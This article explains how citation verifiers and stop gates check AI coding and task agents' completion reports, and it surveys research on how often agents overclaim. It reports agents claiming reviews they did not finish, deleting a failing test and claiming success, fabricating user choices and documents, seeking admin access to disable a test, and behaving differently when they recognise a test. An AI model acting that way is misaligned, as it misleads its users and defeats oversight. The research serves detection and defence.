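# Citation Verifiers and Stop Gates for AI Agents

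## Claims, evidence and the decision to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as running commands and editing files. When it finishes, it writes a report of what it did. The person who set the task usually reads the report but not all the work behind it, so a false report can make unfinished work look finished. Engineers have built two kinds of program to catch this. A citation verifier takes each claim in the report, meaning each checkable statement, and looks for the command, file or source that supports it. A stop gate runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work with a reason. Much of the research concerns coding agents, whose work leaves traces that software can inspect, but similar checks exist for agents that answer financial questions or send email.

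### How an agent run ends

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools and keeps the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message that doesn't request one, which ends the run.

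Anthropic's agent software documentation gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, runs the tests again, and writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This claim is true, since the tests ran after the edit and the harness recorded their output. But nothing in the loop required the second test run, and the loop would have ended the same way if the model had written that sentence right after the edit.

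Loops of this kind are the usual design. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) counted them in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the dominant frameworks treat the agent's report as the outcome, because the harness marks the step complete and the next step begins. It also notes that DeepSeek's documentation for a harness released in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration". GitHub's Copilot goes slightly further. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the Copilot harness always emits an "idle" signal when the loop ends, but emits a "task complete" signal only if the model declares the task done. When Copilot works unattended and the loop ends without that declaration, the harness prompts the model to continue until it can make one. This ensures that the model makes a declaration, but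 not that the declaration is true.

The transcript, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, makes a real check possible. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for reviewing agent sessions on top of such records. They observe that a reviewer usually starts from a claim in the final report and works backward rather than reading the log from top to bottom, asking which file contains the evidence, which command produced that file, and whether any test checked it. The files themselves matter too, because an agent's main product is often the code it changed rather than its message about the change.

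### Two devices, two questions

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a rounding bug in a billing program, check all 40 source files for the same bug, and explain the fix with a citation. The agent reports "I read all 40 files", "all 212 tests pass", "no other file has the bug", "the rounding error is fixed", and "the library's documentation requires this rounding mode", with a link. According to the transcript, the agent opened only 31 files. All 212 tests passed when it ran them, but it then edited the program once more and stopped without running them again.

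A citation verifier would look up each of those five claims separately. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes one way to do this. An investigator examines an agent's work and gives each claim a locator, which is the address of the evidence. Ordinary code compares exact claims, such as figures, with the stored values. A separate language model checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the passage at the address. If the verifier cannot retrieve the source at the address, it rejects the claim and returns the reason to the investigator. In one example, the investigator's claim that the agent had emailed a report is rejected for this reason.

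A stop gate determines whether the run may end. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes gates that run when the agent tries to finish and reopen its work for checking and revision. Some gates ignore the agent's statements. The gate in *Bounded Loops* reads the workspace files but not the transcript, and its code is stored where the agent cannot write. If a gate like this were used on the billing program with "the test suite passes" as its only condition, the run would end once the agent reran the tests successfully, and the claim "I read all 40 files" would remain in the report unchecked.

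In the opposite case, the report is true but the work is unfinished. Suppose the agent writes instead, "I opened 31 of the 40 files. The tests passed before my last edit and I have not run them since." A citation verifier should pass this report because every statement in it is true. A stop gate should still refuse, because the company asked for 40 files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, holding that an agent that openly reports incomplete work has not overclaimed, however little it did. If the report leaves out the number of files, a citation verifier has no statement to check. Only a gate with the 40 files among its completion conditions, the requirements fixed before the work started, would detect the shortfall.

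Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can make a sensible decision to stop and still report poorly on where they stopped. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks in broken environments, along with a tool for handing the problem to a human. When agents used the tool, their messages almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of the messages only partly described how far the work had got and what the agent had verified.

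A single program can both check an agent's claims against evidence and decide whether the agent may stop. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a gate that lets an agent return "complete" only with a certificate tying every required answer to a recorded tool result. The gate checks that the result exists, that the tool call succeeded, that the result concerns the right entity and dates, and that recomputing the answer from it gives the same value. If any check fails, the gate returns "continue" with reasons. The certificate covers only the answers the task required, and Liu claims only that the record supports them, so any error in the record carries over to the certificate.

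### What a report can get wrong

"I read all 40 files" is a claim about an action, so a reader can check it against the agent's transcript without looking at the billing code. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as work that an agent reports doing but that its own transcript shows it did not do, regardless of the quality of what it delivered. In their tests, agents that had left files unopened still claimed a complete review about half the time.

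The tests behind "all 212 tests pass" did run and pass, but the program has changed since. The claim is about the current program, so the evidence is stale. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes using coding agents to develop a commercial design product, makes it a strict rule that evidence for one version of the code cannot prove a claim about another. In one episode, a new commit (a saved change to the code) arrived after approval, and the workflow threw out both the approval and the earlier test results. "The last edit was harmless" is also a claim that needs evidence, although insisting on this can look pedantic when the edit only touched a comment. In the billing case, nobody has that evidence.

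"The rounding error is fixed" is a claim about an outcome, how the program behaves, and even a complete and current record can mislead about that. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced a case in Django, a widely used web framework. Calling "flush" on an output object should push waiting text out at once, but a bug meant that it had no effect on the underlying stream. One model's patch made every write trigger a flush but did not fix the explicit flush call. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked only that the underlying stream had received at least one flush. The writes had supplied one, so the test passed, as did the other official checks that Gao ran. The agent had done real work and the test results were current, but the operation that users had complained about still did not work. The patch also broke output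 objects that accept writes but have no flush function, which had worked until then.

More ordinary failures follow the same pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a feature item by item. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it. Pang and colleagues give the example of a deployment server accepting a request, which shows that the request arrived but does not show that the new version is running.

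"No other file has the bug" is also an outcome claim, but it is harder to support because it requires ruling out the bug in every file. The agent has evidence about 31 files at most. It may well be right about the other nine, but only by luck. Even reading all 40 would not quite prove the claim, since a reader can overlook a bug.

The documentation claim can fail if the source doesn't contain what the report attributes to it. The link might be dead, or the page might never mention rounding, or it might recommend the mode without requiring it. If the page does state the requirement, the claim about the page is accurate even if the documentation is wrong.

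None of these errors is a lie by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. A transcript of tool calls doesn't establish either the belief or the intention. The agent in the billing case may have lost track of the files it had opened. Anthropic's harness, for example, replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long, and an agent working from a summary could easily miscount. A true statement can also be a lie under this definition. The encyclopedia cites a story by Sartre in which a prisoner, meaning to mislead his guards, says that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. A citation verifier would pass the prisoner's statement even though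 he lied.

Researchers who want to measure lying need a different experiment. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first elicits what a model believes and then tests whether the model will contradict that belief under pressure. Citation verifiers skip both steps. That seems to me the right choice for their purpose, because the billing company needs to know that nine files went unread, whatever the reason.

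### Supported, contradicted, unresolved

A checker that can answer only yes or no has to guess about most of the billing report, so designers tend to use three verdicts. A claim is supported when the evidence backs it, contradicted when the evidence conflicts with it, and unresolved when the evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, uses these labels for whether each claim is true. It separately judges whether the agent's transcript backs the claim, because a claim can follow from the transcript and still be false. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) gives a pending payment as an example of an unresolved case, since the payment has not succeeded but has not necessarily failed.

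| Claim | What is at issue | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 files" | An action | Contradicted | The agent opened 31 |
| "All 212 tests pass" | A result that may be out of date | Unresolved | The tests ran before the last edit |
| "No other file has the bug" | An outcome | Unresolved | Nine files remain unread |
| "The rounding error is fixed" | An outcome | Unresolved | No test has run on the final version |
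| "The library's documentation requires this rounding mode" | A source | Unresolved | Nobody has opened the link yet |

The verdict on the 40 files depends on the transcript recording every way the agent could have opened a file. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The log is signed and intact, but the agent may have sent the fourth email outside the logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". For another email, the server log is complete and contains no sign of the required permission, so the absence contradicts the claim that the agent kept to the rules.

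When a gate can't resolve a claim, the cautious rule is to fail closed, which means treating a missing, broken or inconclusive check as no approval. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent's repair to Django used a name that the code had never imported, in a function that the test runner calls at startup. Both test suites crashed before reaching the relevant tests, but the agent still reported a fix. When Gao got around the crash, the tests failed. A gate that looked only for failed tests would have found none in the crashed runs and let the agent finish. Liu's gate returns "continue" rather than letting the agent stop, even when the error is in the gate's own code. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also never counts uncertainty as a pass, and it withholds its top verdicts from any final outcome supported only by recorded evidence, without a fresh observation.

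Bhardwaj and colleagues' gate returns "incapacity" only if someone invoked it wrongly or its own files are missing or unreadable. If a file that the agent had to produce is empty or garbled, the verdict is "reject", because producing the file was the agent's job. This is consistent with calling an unsupported claim unresolved, since the claim might still be true, while an agent that hasn't produced a required file has not met a requirement.

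Failing closed can keep an agent working when it should stop. Liu notes that a gate that always returned "continue" would never let bad work through, but would be useless. Some tasks are also impossible to finish. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, the code folder was read-only and only an administrator could change that. The agent had enough evidence to know this by its fifth step, but it went on to seek administrator access and disable the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out. Their benchmark accepts a better ending, in which the agent stops and marks its work as unverified. A gate that fails closed can allow that ending too, because it can withhold approval of the work and still let the agent stop, as long as the agent reports clearly that the work was not approved.

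## How often agents report work they did not do

A stop gate takes effort to build and delays agents whose work was fine. Whether it is worth having depends on how often agents misreport their work and which kinds of claims they get wrong. Published rates vary from 0.1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

### Claims about reading files

The most detailed evidence comes from OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks that Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), judge whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vet mathematical proofs (240 files) and turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 documents). The tasks are feasible, since even the largest collection fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the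 amount of text a model can take in at once) among the study's eight proprietary models. The prompts don't pressure the agent to cheat, and they ask it to report how it scoped its review.

The researchers planted 15 defects across the five collections. One was a payments function that checks permission only for the first account in a batch, and another was a backup job that reports success when it fails. They then ran 12 models 20 times on each task. The proprietary models, which included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, ran in their own companies' coding tools. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

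The researchers' code identified the lines that appeared in only one file in the collection. It counted a file as touched once a tool returned at least one of that file's unique lines to the agent. A search that returned one such line was enough, but a folder listing that showed only the file's name was not. This test is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. A model judge then compared each final report with the list of untouched files and classified the report's statements to the user.

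Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user, either by explicitly claiming full coverage (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unopened files.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
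| Left files unopened and claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In these tasks, agents' claims to have read everything were false more often than true. The claim was false in 409 runs and true in at most 366.

Some models misled users mainly by not mentioning unfinished work, and others by claiming it was done. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, and none of its reports misled by omission alone. A citation verifier could therefore have caught Opus's misleading reports but would have missed most of Grok's. A stop gate could have caught both models' reports by applying the benchmark's rule, which ordinary code computes from the files and the transcript.

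Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. The misses depend mostly on how much the agents read, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% otherwise. The false claim itself probably doesn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

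Forcing an agent to open every file wouldn't solve the whole problem, since runs that did so still missed nearly a third of the defects. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to sign off. A coverage gate would have passed the runs in which the model approved the proof. In those runs, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form without flagging the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

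The researchers also tested whether it helps to delegate parts of the job to subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

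Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage without improving honesty. That fairly describes the incomplete reviews, but there were far fewer of these with subagents. Across all runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, so a user would still be better off requiring subagents. The remaining gaps would be harder to spot because the agents disclosed hardly any of them.

The researchers measured these rates on long, tedious reviews. They refined the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus and found that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior.

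### Ordinary coding sessions

The problem appears much less common in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of about 8,600 coding sessions by the AI research lab Transluce. A model judge looked for "overselling", meaning that the agent described its work to the user more favorably than the transcript supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers chose to share, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The lab's headline figure of around 2% therefore describes only the public sessions.

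In one of these sessions, an agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the set. In a worse case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, wrote them into a file of decisions for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's own.

The 1.8% and 80.4% rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Zhang's 1.8% is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the job and described it accurately. OverclaimBench's 80.4% covers only runs in which the agent had left files unopened. Across all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% misled the user.

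OverclaimBench's tasks also differ from real sessions. The agent gets hundreds of files and has to report how it covered them, so it could overclaim in nearly every run. A real session may involve two files and a developer watching. Omissions are also hard to find in real sessions, because the judge has to search the whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned, and nobody has listed the required files in advance.

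Zhang counts a case as severe only if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. One agent had no access to a page but listed a menu link on it as "verified working", which was overselling but not severe. A second model also argued against each severe verdict, which should reduce false alarms but may discard some real cases. If an agent honestly lost count of its files, OverclaimBench would count its report as an overclaim, but Zhang would not count it as severe.

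The Transluce figures are the better guide for a team whose agents mostly make small edits while a developer watches. A gate on every session would probably rarely catch anything serious there, and with so few serious cases, false alarms could easily outnumber real catches. OverclaimBench is the better guide for a team that sends agents unattended through 200-file audits, where a check on coverage claims looks well worth adding.

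*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also examines real sessions, but it is not independent of SWE-chat, which supplied 5,785 of its 20,574 sessions. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 22.58% of these objections, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded. The share of sessions with such an objection is lower, at less than 18% even if each of the roughly 3,640 objections came from a different session.

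The method also misses false reports that developers believed, because those developers had no reason to complain. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of complaints while complaints per message fell. But the growth is not statistically significant within editor-based tools alone or command-line tools alone. Some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints.

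### Claims about results

OverclaimBench tests claims about actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers false claims about outcomes, termed "false success". In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. The agents came from eight model families and failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations. Advani identified them by searching for typical phrases, and human labels for a sample of 200 failures matched the search results 91.5% of the time.

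False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and there it tended to produce arguments that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The kind of task mattered even more. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an independent check. Advani treats it as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind and produced just 15 false successes. Other differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

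A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps such as email and payments, and some record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) had recorded success. The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate the chance that a recorded success is false.

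Agents do worse still when they cannot do what the user asked. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average and usually guessed an answer. When the file opened but lacked the information, they failed to report this in 76.4% of cases. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. The researchers classed an agent as honest if its reply or the fake file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labeled them, so its rate on this measure was zero.

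For the three models that the researchers studied further, no longer requiring a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, cut unreported failures by 22 to 40 percentage points. Explicit instructions to report problems and not to guess also helped, but the rate of unreported failures was still 25% to 50%. Many automated pipelines require fixed formats. They can include "could not complete" among the permitted answers so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

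The obstacles were deliberate, so these percentages measure what agents do once they are stuck, not how often they get stuck. For a gate designer, a file with the right name is weak evidence that the work was done if the agent could have written the file itself.

### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card describing the safety tests for each major model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". According to the Opus 5 card, the model can also pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, which may help explain the subagent results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. OverclaimBench provides outside figures for the same generation of models. In incomplete runs, Opus 5 misled the user 59.0% of the time, Fable 5 75.5%,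 Sonnet 5 82.7%, and the three GPT-5.6 models together 93.6%.

The main findings in the companies' own documents tend to cover more than false claims of completion. In agentic coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and recorded about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so the result doesn't mean that Astra makes half as many false claims of completion.

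Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) that tell it to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from overclaiming, which agents do without being asked.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) critiques the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The main criticism is that the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until somebody measures that, a good honesty score from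 a company's audit is weak evidence about the model's reports in ordinary work.

### Possible causes

Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which they note their experiment did not test. The first is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader scores the attempts. If the grader can't tell from a convincing summary whether the work was done, a report that includes a gap may score lower than one that describes the work as complete, and training then discourages the model from reporting gaps.

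OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Other experiments have found that training on human ratings can make models better at convincing the raters without a matching gain in correctness. OpenAI also trained o3 to admit failure on impossible tasks and reported an improvement, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in most of their incomplete reviews. The training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to tedious ones, but nobody has isolated the reason.

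The second explanation does not require a faulty grader. Suppose the training tasks were all easy enough for the model to do everything it reported. A model that had learned to finish the work would then have behaved the same way, and earned the same rewards, as one that had learned to report that the work was finished. Their behavior would differ only later, on a long job where reporting that the work is finished takes much less effort than finishing it.

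Both explanations predict more overclaiming on harder tasks, so finding that pattern wouldn't show which one is right. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did find more cheating on its hardest tasks. On AppWorld, Advani found the opposite pattern. Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. The agents that failed easy tasks had often made only a few calls before claiming to be done. A better test would train otherwise identical models, some with graders that check the work and some with graders that don't, and include tasks that the models cannot finish.

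Guo and colleagues propose that weak signals of failure contribute to false reports. An error message often reaches the agent as just another line of text, with no instruction about what to do next, and the agent continues as if the problem were minor. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports this. In its experiment, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one prompt sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

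That result seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which broken tools did return error messages and agents still concealed the failures. The tasks and prompts differed, though, and an error message may be a weaker signal than a formal failure status. Clearer error signals are still easy enough to add before building a gate, but they would do little for the reviews in OverclaimBench, where the tools worked and the agents stopped opening files.

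## Writing completion conditions before the work starts

Smyth and colleagues could count unopened files because they had a complete list before any agent started. Most requests come without such a list. If the billing company had not specified 40 files, the agent would have had to decide which files to check, and after opening 31 it might have decided that only those were required. Writing the completion conditions first prevents the agent from redefining the task to match the work it has already done.

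### Turning a request into conditions

A condition needs a result, a scope and some evidence that software can inspect. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) wrote such conditions in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* for a storage service that keeps files at several sites. For the request "replicate this file to site B, and confirm it arrived", the file's byte count at site B had to match its expected size within 30 seconds. For a request to delete a file from everywhere, the file's path had to be gone and no site could still hold bytes under its internal identifier. The operator recorded that identifier before the run because it might be hard to find once the path was gone.

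This precision matters because agents often check their work but check the wrong thing. In 56 copying runs with no gate and no injected fault, agents falsely reported success 21 times, and in 20 of those cases they had looked at the service first. Five took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived. Four read the total size of the parent folder instead of the size of the file. Another five saw a file that had arrived after the deadline, and six found nothing at site B but reported success anyway. A condition that specifies the file, the site and the number of bytes rules out the first two mistakes. It still wouldn't catch a corrupted file of the right length, because it doesn't check the file's contents.

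One request can need several kinds of evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. One of the task's 30 criteria concerns the $20,000 goal, a stored value that a program can look up at the end. Another requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data the agent retrieved, so a program has to compare the two. A third requires the agent to have consulted a particular bank account before reporting the total, and only the transcript can show that. *Interlock* (2026), which studies task completion in long-running agents, sorted 99,219 criteria by how one would check them. About 44% required inspecting the delivered content, 41% required recomputing a result, and only 4% required matching text.

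For the billing request, the list might look like this:

| Required result | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reported rounding error is gone | The invoice in the bug report | A test that fails on the original code because the total is wrong, and passes on the final code |
| Existing behavior still works | The 212 existing tests, by name | A run after the last edit in which all 212 ran and passed |
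| Every source file has a finding: bug present or absent | The 40 files, by path | Tool results containing every line of all 40 files, and an entry for each in the report |
| A source supports the rounding mode | The documentation for the library version in use | The retrieved page and the passage that states the requirement |

Writing the list shows that the request didn't say whether the agent should fix other copies of the bug or only report them. The company should decide this before the run. The third condition is stricter than OverclaimBench's test for a touched file, but meeting it still establishes only coverage.

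Whoever writes the conditions should run them on the untouched project first. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which builds command-line tasks for testing agents, requires at least one check to fail before the work starts, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. The checks also query the running software rather than look for particular settings or commands, so that any correct solution passes. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies a similar rule to tasks that change stored data, and revises any target that is already met at the start. In the billing list, the 212 tests may well pass before the agent begins, so they can show that the agent broke nothing but not that it fixed anything.

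### When no change is the right answer

A benchmark designer can rewrite a task whose completion condition is already met, but a company can't do this when it doesn't know that a bug report is out of date. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such reports with FixedBench, a set of 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The researchers had already applied the correct fix for each bug, so the right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests or documentation without penalty. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

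The wording of the task had a large effect. The researchers tried four versions with two of the models:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 correctly made no change | GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

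Asking agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. With Sonnet, agents realized that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), but many of those told only to fix it edited the code anyway. They apparently thought success required an edit. A completion condition can cause the same problem. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The system's completion rule for modification tasks requires a changed file whenever the harness has saved the original for comparison. If the file were already correct, the agent would have to make a needless edit or end the run as a failure.

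So the billing conditions should list "no change was needed" as an acceptable result, but require evidence for it too. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents 150 projects in which a weaker model had applied a faulty fix. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3% when the instructions let it report that the bug was gone. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent's statement that it couldn't reproduce the bug is therefore weak evidence that no change was needed. Better evidence would be a test that fails on the version the customer complained about and passes on the current one, together with unchanged source files.

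The definition of "cannot be done" needs the same care. If the library's documentation site is down, the agent should be able to return the failed request as evidence and leave the fourth billing condition unmet. The exception should cover only that condition, because otherwise the agent could use one dead link to justify leaving nine files unread.

### Who should write the conditions

Once an agent has started work, it should not decide what counts as finished. By then it can identify which conditions are hard and narrow them, such as by changing "all 40 source files" to "the files that handle rounding", without changing any code. The narrower condition may be sensible, and sometimes the original condition is wrong, for example because one of the 40 files no longer exists. The agent should then be able to propose a change, but someone else should approve it, and the original wording should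 stay in the record.

Whoever controls the completion conditions can still show them to the agent. Orzechowski and colleagues ran 56 copying tasks with the usual prompt and 56 with a prompt that also gave the exact target, the condition and the deadline. Missed conditions fell from 23 to 8. The second prompt also told agents to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out, which may account for some of the improvement. Agents still reported six of the eight remaining failures as complete, so telling them the condition did not make their reports reliable.

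The person who made a request is best placed to write its scope and exceptions, because only that person knows whether a test folder counts as source code or whether a partial answer is useful. However, writing conditions by hand takes work. In the storage experiments, an operator filled in a template for each type of task, which is quick when the tasks are similar. In one trial, a model filled in the templates correctly for all 112 goals, but the goals came from the same templates. Deriving conditions from an unrestricted request is harder, and Orzechowski and colleagues leave that problem open.

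For bug fixes, a test written before the fix is often the good condition that takes the least work to write. In its guidance for engineers, Anthropic recommends that the agent first reproduce the bug as a test, and that the engineer confirm that the test fails for the expected reason and save it. The agent then starts on the fix, while a rule in the harness blocks edits to the test files. The reason for the failure matters because a test with a misspelled import also fails, and would pass as soon as the agent corrected the spelling. In the billing case, the test should fail because the invoice total is a cent off. A test of this kind is good evidence about the case it covers. Anthropic calls it proof that the bug is gone, which is too strong because that case can be narrower than the complaint, as in Gao's Django example.

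A separate model that sees the request but not the solution can also write the conditions. *Veritas* (2026) has a harness write a checking program from the task statement and the initial files, without the answer. In *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), which covers simulated laboratory work, one agent writes the program that carries out a procedure, and another writes the success conditions from the procedure alone. Ordinary code then confirms that every step has a condition and that the conditions refer to objects that exist. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* also compiles its task conditions separately from the work. This separation keeps the model from copying the solution's mistakes into the conditions, but two models can still misread the request in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only that their workers and gates are separate objects, not that their errors are unrelated.

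Anthropic has also tried a compromise in a harness for building whole applications. Before writing code for each stage, the building agent proposes what it will make and how to test it, and an evaluating agent reviews the proposal until the two agree. One stage, a level editor for a game maker, had 27 criteria. The harness also includes a planning agent that expands the user's short request into a full specification. Without the planner, the builder chose a smaller project and produced an application with fewer features. A gate that enforced only what the builder had proposed would have approved that smaller application.

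For the billing task, the company could reasonably write the scope and exceptions, the agent could write the reproduction test before the fix, and a separate model could check the list for omissions. The company should approve the final list, which is short enough to read in a minute.

### Checks that pass without checking

A well-chosen condition can still fail in the code that enforces it. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two such defects. They call a check vacuous if it passes when the work it should check is missing or empty. In notation, P(∅) is true, where P is the rule and ∅ is the missing or empty work.

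Their simplest example is an agent that repairs a set of accounts. The gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both rules, because zero equals zero and there are no transactions without a category. An agent could therefore finish in one attempt by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced this. The fix was to record the identifiers of the original transactions and require all of them to be present at the end. This is better than requiring a non-empty ledger, since it also catches an agent that deletes only the problem rows.

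A gate can also pass a document because its own search finds nothing to check. Another of their gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to any series on a list of known law reporters, which are published series of court decisions. When a document cited an invented case in an unlisted series, the search found no citations, so the gate found no invalid ones and passed the document. Invented citations are especially likely to name an unlisted series. The gate could instead search for anything in the form of a citation and treat any it can't check against the list as unresolved.

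Reviewers miss these defects because each rule is correct as written. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 57 of the 69 packaged agent tasks in their own catalogue and found 47 vacuous gates. All of that code had passed review and shipped. They found the same defect in 14 of their own software tests, including three security tests that still passed after they disabled the feature being tested. Their first program for finding such tests detected only one of the two common forms. These counts come from one group's code and don't show how common vacuous gates are elsewhere, but the group kept producing them even while looking for them.

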